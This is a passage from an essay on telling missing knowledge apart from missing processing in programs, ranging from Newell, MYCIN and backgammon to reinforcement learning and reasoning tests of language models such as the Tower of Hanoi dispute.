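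Finzi and colleagues also apply the idea to AlphaZero, which learnt without human games. Its training procedure and the rules of the games are short. Shannon's theory therefore implies that AlphaZero gained little or no information. Kolmogorov complexity, which measures an object by the length of the shortest program that produces it, implies the same. Dietterich's assumption of unlimited resources led to a similar conclusion about a grandmaster's years of study.

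Finzi and colleagues think this is clearly inadequate, since AlphaZero's networks are large and play better than any human. A player with limited time benefits from patterns that take a great deal of computation to find. They make a similar argument about Conway's Game of Life. An observer with unlimited resources can simulate every cell, while one with limited resources does better to learn which shapes appear and how they move across the grid.

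A rough way to estimate epiplexity is to train a neural network on the data and plot its prediction error during training. The estimate is the area between this curve and the final error. On random digits the error hardly falls, so the area is close to zero.

Epiplexity supports the view that a program can gain knowledge by computation alone, at least if its resources are limited. But it measures an amount of structure and does not identify K. Finzi and colleagues say that it does not show whether the structure is relevant to a particular task. If a chess network and a network trained on French novels had learnt equally large models, they would have the same score, and the score would not be enough to tell whether either network knew about draws by repetition.

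### Naming the task and the budget

Levesque's logic limits inference without reference to time or purpose. The other accounts avoid omniscience by adding details of the agent's processing or situation. These details differ, but they affect ordinary speech in much the same way, so that "the program knows K" becomes "the program knows K for this task, within this budget".

An ascription that includes a processing limit is much less convenient than Newell's, because the observer needs to know roughly how fast the agent works and what method it uses, which Newell's observer did not. It also supports fewer predictions. If we are told only that a program knows that 101 × 103 is 10403, we may expect it to be able to factor 10403, but we have no reason to expect this if we are told that it can confirm the product when someone suggests the two primes.

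The circumstances often set the limit on processing. A tournament chess program has to move before its clock runs out, and a bank chooses an encryption scheme that should outlast any realistic attack. When the circumstances don't set a limit, speakers have to state one. Otherwise, an engineer who assumes a limit of ten divisions and another who assumes thirty could argue about whether a program knows that 10403 is not prime, even though they agree about everything the program does.

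## If a repair changes only the processing, has knowledge been added?

A programmer can often get a better action out of a program without adding a fact to it. She may swap two lines of code or move one rule above another, and the program then does something it could not do before. Newell thought such a change probably adds knowledge, though most people would say it alters only the processing. He wrote that if rearranging the processing leads a program to select action A, we can expect that additional knowledge has come in with the change, for example from the mind of the programmer who made it. He added that accidents can sometimes upset this expectation.

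The claim becomes more plausible when we count the alternatives. There are 10! = 3,628,800 ways to order a list of ten rules. If only one order makes the program select A, a programmer who orders the list at random will almost certainly miss it, so one who gets it right the first time must have had information to guide her. Picking out that order takes log₂ 3,628,800 ≈ 21.8 bits of information. If half of the orders would work, she needs only one bit, and luck could easily explain her success.

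But this shows only that the programmer used some information. She might have got it by running the program on thousands of orders and watching the results, in which case it came from the tests rather than from her mind. The information also might have had nothing to do with K.

### Four ways to repair a program

Newell was writing about a program that could not select A with its existing processes and data, however long it ran. His claim therefore does not cover buying a faster machine, which requires no knowledge of chess and only speeds up what the program could already do.

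A longer time limit is much the same, although the programmer has to edit the program to change it. But suppose she tells the program to search for longer whenever its king is under attack. She has now used her knowledge of chess to allocate the time. This is control knowledge, or knowledge of which step to try next, as distinct from knowledge of the subject matter. With unlimited time the program would choose the same moves without her instruction, so Newell's claim does not cover this repair either, even though she plainly supplied knowledge.

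Correcting a bug may or may not add knowledge. Suppose a chess program counts how often each position has occurred, but scores a draw only when the count is *more than* three. It will fail to avoid threefold repetitions however long it searches. To correct this, the programmer has to know the rule, and her correction puts it into the program. Newell's claim fits this case well.

Now suppose that the rule is right, but the routine that reads the list of moves stops one move too soon. A programmer who has never played chess could find this mistake, because it occurs in programs of every kind. She repairs it with knowledge of programming, and the rule about repetition was already in the code. By Newell's design-time saying, the code held the rule, since some process could have used it. By his third saying, the program could not avoid the draw because it lacked that rule. The two sayings therefore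 allow a program to lack something that one of its parts holds.

Reordering a list of rules can separate K from the programmer's contribution even more sharply. Suppose someone enters the fact that Ann is Bob's parent into Prolog, along with these two rules:

1. *x* is an ancestor of *y* if some *z* is an ancestor of *y* and *x* is a parent of *z*
2. *x* is an ancestor of *y* if *x* is a parent of *y*

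Prolog tries rules in the order in which they appear. When asked whether Ann is Bob's ancestor, it starts with the first rule, which requires it to find an ancestor of Bob. To do that, it starts the first rule again, so it never reaches the second. If the programmer swaps the rules, Prolog answers "yes" at once. The old program would never have given this answer, even with unlimited time, so the case satisfies Newell's condition. Yet the two versions contain the same statements about families, and to make the repair the programmer needed to know only how Prolog searches.

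| Repair | Could the old program have selected A with unlimited time? | What the repairer has to know |
|---|---|---|
| Faster machine | Yes | Nothing about the task |
| Longer limit for all moves | Yes | Nothing about the task |
| Longer limit when the king is attacked | Yes | Some chess |
| Wrong number in the repetition rule | No | The rule |
| Routine that stops one move too soon | No | How to read a list |
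| Prolog rules in the wrong order | No | How Prolog searches |

Newell's claim covers the last three rows. The repairer supplies knowledge in all three, but only one repair supplies the knowledge that the program appeared to lack. So even if Newell is right that a successful rearrangement brings in knowledge, the success does not show that the program was missing K.

### How physicians were to correct MYCIN

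Designers of expert systems had to decide in advance what kind of repair to expect. MYCIN recommended treatment for infections by applying several hundred rules, such as one linking alcoholism to certain bacteria that cause meningitis. When it gave bad advice, a physician could usually see that something was wrong but didn't know how to program, so a programmer had to interpret the complaint and decide what to change.

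Randall Davis wanted to remove the go-between. In *Interactive Transfer of Expertise* (1977), he described TEIRESIAS, a program that conversed with the physician in a restricted form of English and guided him in writing new rules. It could show which rules had led to a conclusion. The physician then had to identify which difference between MYCIN's knowledge and his own explained their different results.

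This procedure assumes that there is such a difference, and Davis said so openly. He assumed that programmers had already chosen and debugged the control structure, the part of the program that decides how to apply the rules, and that the expert's task was to add to what the program knew. He listed four possible faults: a piece of knowledge could be missing, it could be wrong, the program's vocabulary could be unable to express it, or the control structure or form of representation could be at fault. TEIRESIAS dealt with most faults of the first three kinds and did not attempt the fourth.

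This division of labour is sensible because it spares physicians from debugging search procedures and programmers from guessing at medicine. But it also makes a successful session with TEIRESIAS poor evidence about why MYCIN had failed. If the physician's new rule fixed the problem, the old program may have lacked that knowledge, or the rule may have compensated for a fault in the control structure that TEIRESIAS gave the physician no way to report.

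Davis also developed meta-rules, which are rules about the use of other rules. One of MYCIN's meta-rules for pelvic abscesses recommended trying rules that mention Enterobacteriaceae, a family of bacteria common in the gut, before rules that mention gram-positive rods, another group of bacteria. An expert could therefore add some control knowledge in the same form as medical knowledge.

### What the order of the clauses contained

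William Clancey examined MYCIN's rules for use in GUIDON, his tutoring program, which was meant to teach medical students what the physicians knew. Clancey (1983) reports in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* that MYCIN could explain surprisingly little to a student. It could show which rule had prompted a question, but it could not explain why the rule was true, or why MYCIN tried to establish that an infection was meningitis before asking whether it was bacterial.

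The rule about alcoholism shows where some of the answers were hidden. In simplified form, it reads:

If the infection is meningitis, only circumstantial evidence is available, the meningitis is bacterial, the patient is over 17, and the patient is an alcoholic, then there is evidence for two particular bacteria.

The order of these conditions makes no logical difference, but MYCIN checked them in sequence. The first three established the context, so that MYCIN settled general questions before particular ones. The age condition came before the alcoholism condition because of an assumption that children are not alcoholics. If the age condition came last, MYCIN would reach the same conclusion about a four-year-old, but it would first ask whether the child was an alcoholic.

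Clancey drew the tree of goals that the rules created and listed the goals in the order in which MYCIN settled them. It first determined whether there was an infection, then which broad kind, then whether the laboratory samples were contaminated, and so on down to particular bacteria. The people who wrote the rules had built in this plan of going from the general to the particular by choosing what to put first, but no rule stated it.

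Clancey's work on MYCIN is strong evidence for Newell's view that arranging a program can add knowledge to it. When Clancey set out to write MYCIN's strategy down explicitly in a new program, NEOMYCIN, he and his colleagues spent many hours with MYCIN's original authors finding out what the rules' conditions were for. The authors knew more than the rules stated, and some of that knowledge had affected MYCIN only through the order of the conditions.

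When several rules bore on the same question, MYCIN tried them in numerical order, and the numbers reflected only the order in which someone had typed the rules in. If the rule about alcoholism had a lower number than the one about steroids, MYCIN asked about alcohol first. There was no medical reason for this order, though a student watching the program might have inferred that a good physician follows it too. Newell's exception for accidents is needed here, because the order of the rules can look as deliberate as the program's other ordering, which does contain something an expert knew.

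Whether the clause order counts as knowledge in Newell's sense depends on which action we choose as A. If A is the diagnosis, the order is only control knowledge, much like the heuristics that LEX learnt for solving integrals. A question to the patient is certainly an action from the point of view of a child's parents. If A is the question, the order matters even with unlimited time, because more computing would never lead MYCIN to skip asking about the child's drinking.

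Clancey thought that meta-rules recorded this kind of knowledge badly. The meta-rule about pelvic abscesses combines a general strategy, considering common causes first, with a medical fact, that Enterobacteriaceae cause pelvic infections more often than gram-positive rods do. NEOMYCIN stored these separately. Its strategic rules referred to the "common causes" or "unusual causes" of a disease, and the names of those causes came from a classification of diseases. An instruction about what to try next can evidently contain both control knowledge and subject knowledge, and a programmer who reorders two rules may be adding either or both.

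### The same rule as data and as code

In *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"* (1993), Clancey returned to the condition about age and asked how putting it before the condition about alcoholism differs from adding an explicit rule that a patient under 13 is probably not an alcoholic. MYCIN did not understand what alcoholism was in either case, so it is hard to see why the added rule should make the meaning any more explicit.

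In practice, any part of the program can use the explicit rule, including one that explains its reasoning, and an expert can find and correct it in one place. The clause order works only within a single rule, so the author has to arrange it again in every other rule that mentions alcohol. Cummins's expert repairer, who always checks the plug but cannot use the idea for anything else, is similarly limited.

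It is still unclear whether the clause order is data or processing. The part of MYCIN that reads and applies rules treats them as data, including the order of their clauses. Clancey also considered the rules a program, because he found that the people who wrote them had been using them as a programming language. A compiler could even turn all the rules into machine code, leaving no list of rules, and MYCIN would still ask the same questions and recommend the same drugs.

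We can state this more generally. For any program *P* with data *D*, we can write an interpreter *I* that treats *P* as more data and behaves in the same way:

*I*(*P*, *D*) = *P*(*D*)

An engineer who regards *P* as the program will call a change to *P* a change in processing, while one who regards *I* as the program will call it new data. They may agree about everything the computer does. So we can't decide whether a repair added knowledge by looking at which file the programmer edited.

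Newell's criterion does not depend on where we draw the line between a program's processes and its data, because he applied it to both together. Moving the line does not change which actions the whole program could select with unlimited resources. The question in this section's title holds up less well, because "the repair changed only the processing" describes the repair from one of several points of view. It is more useful to ask which actions the program can now select that it could not before, and what the repairer had to know.

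### Berliner's backgammon program

Newell contrasted MYCIN with a contribution to processing called SNAC, the method behind Berliner's improved backgammon program, BKG. SNAC is the better test of his distinction because it changed how the program combined facts about backgammon.

BKG could not rely on looking ahead. Two dice can fall in 21 different ways and there are about 20 ways to play each throw, so every further turn multiplies the number of positions by roughly 400. BKG instead scored the position after each possible play and chose the play with the best score. The score *V* had the form

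*V* = *A*₁*F*₁ + *A*₂*F*₂ + … + *A*ₙ*F*ₙ

where each *F* measures some feature of the position and each *A*, which Berliner called an application coefficient, expresses how much that feature matters in the present situation. The name SNAC stands for smoothness, nonlinearity and application coefficients.

Berliner (1980), in *Backgammon Computer Program Beats World Champion*, used an example from chess to explain why smoothness matters. A king is safest in a corner while many pieces are on the board, but belongs in the centre once most of them have gone. Suppose a program has one scoring rule for the middle game, another for the endgame, and a sharp boundary between them. If its king is in the corner and one more exchange of pieces would make the position an endgame, the program will try hard to avoid the exchange, and may move a good rook to a bad square just to keep the position on the favourable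 side of the boundary.

As an invented example, let *m* be the total value of the pieces left on the board, and suppose a king in the corner scores +1 when *m* is above 20 and −1 otherwise. If *m* is now 21, exchanging rooks, which are worth 5 each, reduces *m* to 11 and lowers the king's score by 2 points. If the king's score is instead (*m* − 20)/20, the same exchange lowers it by only half a point, from 0.05 to −0.45. The program then has much less reason to ruin its position to avoid the exchange.

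The last version without SNAC solved 45 per cent of the 74 problems it could attempt from an instructional book, even though Berliner had used those problems to tune it. A version with SNAC solved 66 per cent of all 77 without being tuned on them. The program's share of points against the best commercial backgammon computer rose from 56 to 78 per cent with SNAC. In July 1979 the program beat the world champion, Luigi Villa, by 7 points to 1, though Berliner's analysis confirmed that Villa was the better player and that the program had been luckier with the dice.

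By Newell's own criterion, this seems to have been a gain in knowledge. The old program did almost no searching, so with more time it would have computed the same scores and made the same plays, even in positions where only the new version finds the right one. Newell's third saying would therefore let us explain the old program's mistakes by a lack of knowledge, yet he counted SNAC as a contribution to processing.

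The two judgements are compatible if they are about different things. In discussing SNAC, Newell was classifying what researchers had learnt, and he wrote that it had not added to "our" formulation of knowledge about backgammon. Players already understood that the importance of a feature changes gradually during a game. Researchers learnt from Berliner how to build a scoring function that reflects this. A repair can therefore use a new method to give a program knowledge that the field already had.

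Berliner's evidence partly supports describing SNAC as processing. He found that the exact shape of the smooth transition hardly mattered, which suggests that the program gained more from removing the jumps than from any precise fact about the game. In *Making Judgments* (1980), he also claimed that the method was quite general, and reported that such functions tend to do better than hand-written lists of separate cases as a subject gets larger. If a method works in many subjects, its success probably doesn't come from facts about one of them.

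The comparison is less clean than Newell's use of it suggests, because the later versions also contained 15 to 20 per cent more information about backgammon. Berliner was sure that this could not account for the improvement, but he did not report a version with only the extra information or only SNAC. He also thanked Newell for suggestions that had greatly helped in formulating the method, so Newell was not judging it as an outsider.

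Berliner's experience raises a different doubt, about the word "imported". He was little more than a beginner when he started, and his play improved considerably as he worked out how to express ideas about the game. By 1980, when he asked the program for its best move, it suggested a better one than he had in mind about 5 per cent of the time. He can hardly have copied those moves from what he already knew. Clancey came to a similar view of MYCIN. Its builders had thought they were transferring knowledge that experts already had, but he later decided that they had been constructing new models of medicine together with the experts. A repair may therefore add knowledge that nobody had before it was made.

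### Did reinforcement learning add the ability?

Knowledge and processing are even harder to separate in a language model, because the same weights contain what it has learnt of both. Engineers first train a base model to predict text. They can then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems, a checker marks its answers, and training adjusts the weights to make attempts like the successful ones more likely. Nobody has to show the model a correct solution. Some researchers think this gives models new abilities, while others think it makes them more reliable at what they could already do.

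A single attempt by each model cannot settle this, because both views predict that the trained model will do better. Yue and others (2025) therefore compared base and trained models over many samples. If a model has probability *p* of solving a problem on each independent attempt, its chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

Suppose that on a test of 100 problems, a base model has a 5 per cent chance of solving each of 90 problems and no chance of solving the other ten. After training, the model has a 90 per cent chance of solving each of 70 of those 90 and no chance of solving the rest. On one attempt at the test, the base model averages 4.5 correct answers and the trained model 63. After 200 attempts, the base model will almost certainly have solved all 90 problems at least once, while the trained model will have solved only 70. Training made the model far more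 reliable on 70 problems but unable to solve 20 that it could sometimes solve before.

The opposite pattern, in which the trained model solves problems that the base model never solves, would be evidence of a new ability, but not conclusive evidence. A base model with a 1 in 10,000 chance of solving a problem on each attempt has only about a 2 per cent chance of solving it within 200 attempts, so an observer would probably record the ability as absent. Lucky guesses can also make a model appear to have an ability it lacks. If every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, a model that guesses blindly has a 63 per cent chance of being right at least once in 1,000 attempts. A fair comparison therefore has to check the reasoning as well as the answer.

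A more basic problem with crediting the base model with everything it produces in many attempts is that someone else has to pick out the right answer. Newell's criterion is about what a program could lead itself to *select*. Suppose the base model gives the right answer to a problem 5 per cent of the time and a particular wrong answer 20 per cent of the time. If it chooses whichever answer it produces most often, more attempts will make it more certain to choose the wrong one, even though it can produce the right one. After training has raised the right answer to 60 per cent, the same method will select it.

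If a base model can recognise the right answer among its attempts, then with enough time it could have selected that answer before training, and reinforcement learning saves the model the search. So two researchers who agree about every sample may still disagree about whether the ability is new, because one assumes the base model can reliably check its answers and the other does not.

Long solutions create another difficulty. Suppose a proof needs ten steps and the base model gets each one right with probability 0.1, independently of the others. It will complete the proof about once in ten billion attempts. If training on shorter problems raises the probability of each step to 0.9, the model will succeed about 35 per cent of the time (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35). The base model could already produce each step, but in practice nobody could have got the whole proof from it. We can fairly call the trained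 model "more reliable" or "newly able", depending on how many attempts we allow.

### How much information the training supplied

Newell's claim suggests asking instead how much knowledge could have come in from outside. In reinforcement learning, the checker takes the programmer's place. A verdict of right or wrong carries at most one bit, and on average much less when the model almost always fails. If the model succeeds once in a thousand attempts, the average verdict carries about 0.011 bits, so a thousand verdicts supply about 11 bits. If it never succeeds, the verdicts are all the same and training has no successful attempt to favour. An engineer can get round this by starting with easier problems or giving marks for partial success, but she then supplies more information, including her own idea of what counts as progress.

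Donoway and others (2025) studied how little training is enough for elicitation, or getting a model to show an ability it already has. The reasoning is similar to that in the earlier example of a program with both sums and products built in, where a single binary digit was too little to supply the multiplication table.

This applies to training. Suppose specifying K takes *N* bits and training supplied a smaller number, *S*. If the model reliably has K afterwards, at least *N* − *S* bits must have come from somewhere else, presumably the model. For example, specifying a random password of twelve letters and digits takes about 71 bits. If a model can recite the password after training that supplied only ten bits, it must already have had most of that information.

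Even when *S* is small, a repair may have added knowledge. Seventy-one bits of training data are enough to teach a model a password it has never seen. Likewise, if engineers adjust only 100 of a model's billions of numbers and store each with 16 bits, those numbers can hold 1,600 bits, more than twice the 664 bits needed for the multiplication grid. The engineers also have to choose which numbers to adjust without looking at the answers, because otherwise the choice itself conveys information.

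We can infer even less from a large *S*, since training is wasteful. Engineers may use a million examples to bring out an ability that one well-chosen sentence in the prompt would have brought out equally well. The amount of training used is therefore only an upper limit on how much the model needed.

The main obstacle is calculating *N*. We can do this for a password or a filled grid because we can list the alternatives, but there is no agreed list for "can prove theorems in geometry", so we can't say how many bits it takes to specify that ability. If a few hundred bits of training produce it, the model surely had most of what it needed already. If it takes ten million, the training may have taught the model geometry, or it may have been a very inefficient way of getting it to use the geometry it had.

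## Which tests tell missing knowledge from missing processing?

Training a model is a poor way to find out what it lacked, because the training may add what the engineer is testing for. She can often learn more by leaving the program nearly as it is, changing one condition, and checking whether it now does A. She can give it more time, tell it K, or make the rest of the task easier. She can also look for K inside the program.

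| Test | What a success shows | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Allow more processing | The program could reach A from what it already had | A lucky guess can look like a success, and the wrong kind of extra processing can fail even if nothing is missing |
| Supply K | K was enough, together with everything else the program had | The program may have stored K already without retrieving it, or the hint may give away the answer |
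| Remove other demands of the task | One of those demands had stood in the way | The easier task may no longer require K |
| Look for K inside | K is there in a form that the engineer can recognise | The program may not use it, or the engineer's instrument may have supplied it |

People are most likely to misread the result of supplying K. If the program then succeeds, this shows that K was enough, but not that it had been missing. The same is true of the rules that physicians added to MYCIN. A student who can answer an exam question only after a friend whispers the formula may have learnt the formula but been unable to recall it.

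### Finding Cal's grandmother

A small program has a register of 800 entries, each naming someone's mother, such as "Bea is Cal's mother". It also has a rule that a parent of a parent is a grandparent. Whenever the program needs an entry, it reads the register from the top until it finds one that fits.

Someone asks for Cal's grandmother. The program should find at entry 700 that Bea is Cal's mother, start again from the top, find at entry 600 that Ada is Bea's mother, and print "Ada", which takes 1,300 readings in total. Instead, it prints "don't know".

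Now imagine three faulty copies of the program. One lacks the entry about Ada. Another has the entry but lacks the rule. The third has both but gives up after 1,000 readings, while the other two may make 2,000. All three print "don't know", but they respond differently to the tests:

| Test | Entry missing | Rule missing | Search stops too early |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow 5,000 readings | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
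| Add the entry at the top of the register | Succeeds | Fails | Succeeds |
| Add the rule | Fails | Succeeds | Fails |
| Ask for Cal's mother, then for Bea's mother | Gets only the first right | Gets both right | Gets both right |
| Read the register and the rules | No entry for Bea's mother | No rule | Both are there |

A longer search helps only the copy that stops too early, and adding the rule helps only the copy without it. Adding the entry about Ada helps the copy that lacks it, but also the copy with the short search, which already had it. With the new entry at the top, that copy needs only 702 readings, so it finishes in time. An engineer who ran only this test might wrongly conclude that the copy had no record of Ada.

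She would have avoided this mistake by adding the entry at the bottom. The copy that lacked the entry would have found it there, while the copy with the short search would still have stopped before reaching it. Unfortunately, telling a language model K in its prompt is more like adding the entry at the top. It usually puts K where the model can use it most easily, so it helps models that never had K as well as those that had trouble retrieving it.

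Tests can also miss two faults that occur together. If a copy lacks both the entry and the rule, adding only one of them changes nothing, so an engineer who tried them separately would wrongly rule out both.

The engineer can check that the program is using her entry by making it false, as with the altered multiplication table. If she puts "Zoe is Bea's mother" at the top, the program should answer "Zoe". *Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026) applies this idea to language models that also handle images. It compares how often a model succeeds at a task when it is given no help, correct answers to the steps the task depends on, or wrong answers to those steps. If correct answers raise the success rate and wrong ones lower it, the model is evidently using them. But this doesn't show whether the model already had K. The copy with the short search would also answer "Zoe", although its register contains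 Ada.

### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple supplied K to several language models and found that it hardly helped (*The Illusion of Thinking*, 2025). They were studying reasoning models, which write out their working at length before they answer. One of their puzzles was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from the first of three pegs to the third, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for *n* disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so eight disks take 255 moves and ten take 1,023.

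Models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 solved the small puzzles but began to fail at seven or eight disks. When Shojaee and colleagues put a complete algorithm in the prompt, the models failed at about the same number of disks. This was surprising because following a method should take less computation than inventing one.

If K is the algorithm, this is good evidence that the models didn't fail only because they lacked K, but it doesn't show what else was wrong. Another of the paper's results also suggests that a missing fact was not the problem. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made more than 100 correct moves with ten disks but went wrong before move 50 with twelve. The shortest twelve-disk solution begins by moving the ten smallest disks to the third peg, so its first 1,023 moves are exactly the ten-disk solution. With twelve disks, the model therefore failed on moves that it had shown it could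 produce with ten.

The researchers also gave the models an algorithm for Checkers Jumping, a puzzle in which red and blue checkers have to swap sides. Again it made no difference, but this is weaker evidence. The algorithm was to try possible moves and go back when stuck, so the models still had to do most of the search.

Alex Lawsen thought the tests were at fault. His comment *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), written mostly by the language model Claude Opus, pointed out that models can write only a limited number of tokens (words or pieces of words). At about ten tokens a move, a limit of 64,000 leaves room for the twelve-disk solution but not the thirteen-disk one. He also cited a model that stopped partway, writing that it did so to keep its answer from getting too long.

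But output limits cannot explain the failures at eight disks. The full solution would take only about 2,550 tokens, and the first wrong move typically came at around move 40. Lawsen acknowledged that the models failed well short of the limit, and suggested that they were choosing to stop. But stopping early would leave a correct but incomplete list, and these lists contained wrong moves. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) also reports that no answers were cut short in puzzles of up to eight disks. The Apple researchers have since dropped puzzles with more than twelve disks, where the objection is stronger.

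Lawsen then asked several models instead for a short program that would print the solution for 15 disks. Most of the programs were correct, though he ran too few trials for firm statistics. This suggests that the models had the algorithm in some form. It is weaker evidence that they could have carried it out, because the program is a standard exercise that a model might have memorised. Shojaee and colleagues replied that letting models use programs would be like letting students use software in an exam on integrating by hand.

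Lawsen was right that the original study counted unsolvable cases of a puzzle called River Crossing as failures. In the puzzle, pairs of actors and agents have to cross a river by boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too. If the boat has three seats, six or more pairs can never get across. The Apple researchers removed these cases but noted that the models already failed with three pairs, which need only 11 moves.

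In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues repeated both experiments with Gemini 2.5 Pro. When they used only solvable River Crossing puzzles, the model got as many as 100 pairs across in a boat with four seats. It had the most difficulty with four or five pairs and three seats, where few sequences of crossings work. The number of pairs is therefore a poor measure of how hard the puzzle is.

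For the Tower of Hanoi, Dellibarda Varela and colleagues asked the model for a few moves at a time, starting each request from the position it had reached. This removed the need to write a long answer, but the model still failed consistently with about eight or more disks. Two copies of the model that took turns did worse. They began to struggle at four disks and often made legal moves back and forth without making progress.

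Neither supplying the algorithm nor shortening the answers had worked alone. Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, combined the two by putting a strategy in the prompt and asking for one move at a time, telling the model only the current position. With up to twelve disks, o4-mini, a small reasoning model from OpenAI, had an error rate of at most 8 per cent at every step.

| | The model writes the whole solution | The model writes a few moves at a time |
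|---|---|---|
| Rules only | Fails at seven or eight disks (Shojaee and colleagues) | Fails at about eight disks (Dellibarda Varela and colleagues) |
| Rules and a strategy | Fails at about the same point (Shojaee and colleagues) | At most 8 per cent wrong at any step, up to twelve disks (Pushkin and Abbé) |

This looks like the program that lacked both an entry and a rule. The comparison is imperfect because the results come from different models, and the last cell gives an error rate for single moves. But Pushkin and Abbé also compared several ways of prompting the same models, always including the strategy, and asking for single moves generally worked better than asking for the whole solution.

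An error rate of 8 per cent at each step would ruin a solution of 4,095 moves, but voting can correct such errors. If someone asks for the same move 25 times and the errors are independent, the chance that most of the answers are wrong is about one in 90 million. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Elliot Meyerson and colleagues, 2025) reports using this kind of voting to solve the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes just over a million moves, without a mistake.

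A language model solved this puzzle together with ordinary code that kept track of the disks, prompted it for each move and counted the votes. As with DeepMind's chess player, we can credit the whole system with the ability. The result also shows that the model could supply the moves when prompted for them one by one, but not that it could have organised the job itself.

### Supplying everything except the execution

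The Tower of Hanoi requires a player to choose moves as well as carry them out. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) designed a task that required only carrying out steps. They gave each model a list of common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number from −99 to 99. On every turn they named a word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total. If "apple" is 37 and "chair" is −12, the correct totals after each word are 37 and 25. Because the list was in the prompt and the researchers chose the words, the model did not have to recall facts or plan.

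All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn. By turn 15, though, even Qwen3-32B, the best model in this experiment, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs. The first turn is easier than later ones because the total starts at 0, so the model only has to copy a number. But Sinha and colleagues also tested looking up and adding separately, and the models were much more accurate at each than at the combined task.

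Small errors matter a great deal in a long task. If a model gets each step right with probability *p*, independently of the others, and cannot correct a mistake, the number of steps it can complete with a probability of one half is about

*H* = ln 0.5 / ln *p*

This is 69 steps when *p* is 0.99 and 693 when *p* is 0.999. A researcher who tested the two models on single steps would see almost no difference. On a task of 300 steps, the better model would succeed about 74 per cent of the time and the other about 5 per cent, although both had the same list and instructions.

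The models became less accurate over the course of the conversation. To find out why, the researchers rewrote the record of the conversation so that some of the model's earlier answers were wrong. The more errors the record contained, the more mistakes the model made on turn 100. Larger models handled long records better, but errors in them still reduced accuracy. Earlier errors did not have this effect on versions of Qwen3 that wrote out their working before each answer, even when every earlier answer was wrong.

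The researchers then named many words in a single turn and measured how many a model could add up with at least 80 per cent accuracy:

| Model | Words in one turn |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 |
| Claude-4 Sonnet | 432 |
| Grok 4 | 384 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 |

All of these models wrote out their working before answering. Without it, even very large models could not manage more than six words. The test of allowing more processing clearly works here, because the prompt already contained the words and their numbers. The comparison between DeepSeek-V3, which failed at four words, and DeepSeek-R1, which managed over 100, is less clear, because R1 also had further training.

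These results show that execution errors alone can make a model fail, but not that they caused any particular failure elsewhere. A model that books the wrong flight may have produced a bad plan or lacked information about the baggage rules. The researchers accept that doing well on their task would not guarantee success at such work.

Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, applied a similar explanation to the Tower of Hanoi itself. They asked models for the first *c* moves of a ten-disk puzzle and numbered the disks at random, so that a memorised solution would not help. They also told the models how to choose the disk for each move by writing the move's number in binary and finding the last 1. Move 12, for example, is 1100 in binary. The last 1 is third from the right, so the third-smallest disk moves. Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 still became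 much less accurate as *c* increased.

Raju and Netrapalli suggest that a model attends slightly to the wrong parts of its text, and that these small errors add up until one of them changes the output. Their formula for accuracy has two adjustable numbers, a noise rate *r* and the number of directions in which the model can go wrong. When there are two such directions, the formula simplifies to

accuracy = 1 − exp(−1/(*rc*²))

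If *r* is 0.0001, for example, the model is right 98 per cent of the time for 50 moves, 63 per cent for 100, 22 per cent for 200 and 6 per cent for 400. The rule and the noise rate are the same throughout, although on a graph it would look as though the model had reached the limit of what it knew at around 100 moves.

The formula fitted the results well for most of the eight tasks tested, across about 200,000 prompts. It failed completely when Gemini 2.5 Pro added long numbers, perhaps because the model used different methods for different lengths. When the researchers made the model follow one method, the formula worked again. A good fit is only indirect evidence about the cause, though, since other kinds of error might produce a similar curve.

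Pushkin and Abbé found a different kind of mistake in Checkers Jumping when the models had a strategy specifying which moves to avoid. The models mostly chose good moves but copied the new board incorrectly. On the hardest steps, o4-mini tended to omit a checker from a long row of red ones, and GPT-5.2 tended to add a blue checker.

Voting did not help at these steps, because the model made the same mistake more often than not. With 13 checkers of each colour, o4-mini never solved the puzzle when Pushkin and Abbé asked for one move at a time and took a vote. They then had it write eight moves at a time whenever its answers disagreed, and combined the answers from overlapping sequences. This raised its success rate to 76 per cent.

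GPT-5.2 got its hardest step right only half the time when asked for it directly, but every time when it started two moves earlier and worked forward. A researcher who had only taken a vote over more direct answers might have concluded that the model could not do this step. Researchers can conclude from a failed test that more processing would not help only if they have tried the right kind of processing.

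### Fair tests

Psychologists face a similar problem with children and animals. A child who fails a test may lack the ability it measures, or may have misunderstood the instructions. Cognitive scientists distinguish competence, what someone knows or can do, from performance, what they do on a particular occasion. In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (2020), the psychologist Chaz Firestone applies this distinction to machines that make strange mistakes. A machine may fail where a person succeeds because it lacks the capacity, or because something superficial prevents it from showing what it can do.

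Jennifer Hu and Michael Frank make a related point about language models in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* (2024). Auxiliary demands are the things a test requires besides the ability it is meant to measure. For example, a researcher could test whether a model has learnt that "the keys to the cabinet are" is correct and "the keys to the cabinet is" is not by asking it which is grammatical, but then it also has to understand the question, including the word "grammatical". She can avoid this by comparing the probabilities the model gives the two versions.

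The demands of a test, such as understanding the question, can make comparisons between models unfair. If a large model understands the question easily and a small one does not, the large model will score higher even if both have learnt the same grammar. The difference in their scores would then partly measure how well they understand the question.

Rewording a task is sometimes enough to make it less demanding. Raju and Netrapalli had Gemini 2.5 Flash rewrite numbers as polynomials before multiplying them, so that 352 became 3*x*² + 5*x* + 2 and each digit was labelled with its place. Flash multiplied more accurately this way than the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro did with an ordinary prompt. Flash's earlier mistakes were therefore poor evidence that it did not know how to multiply.

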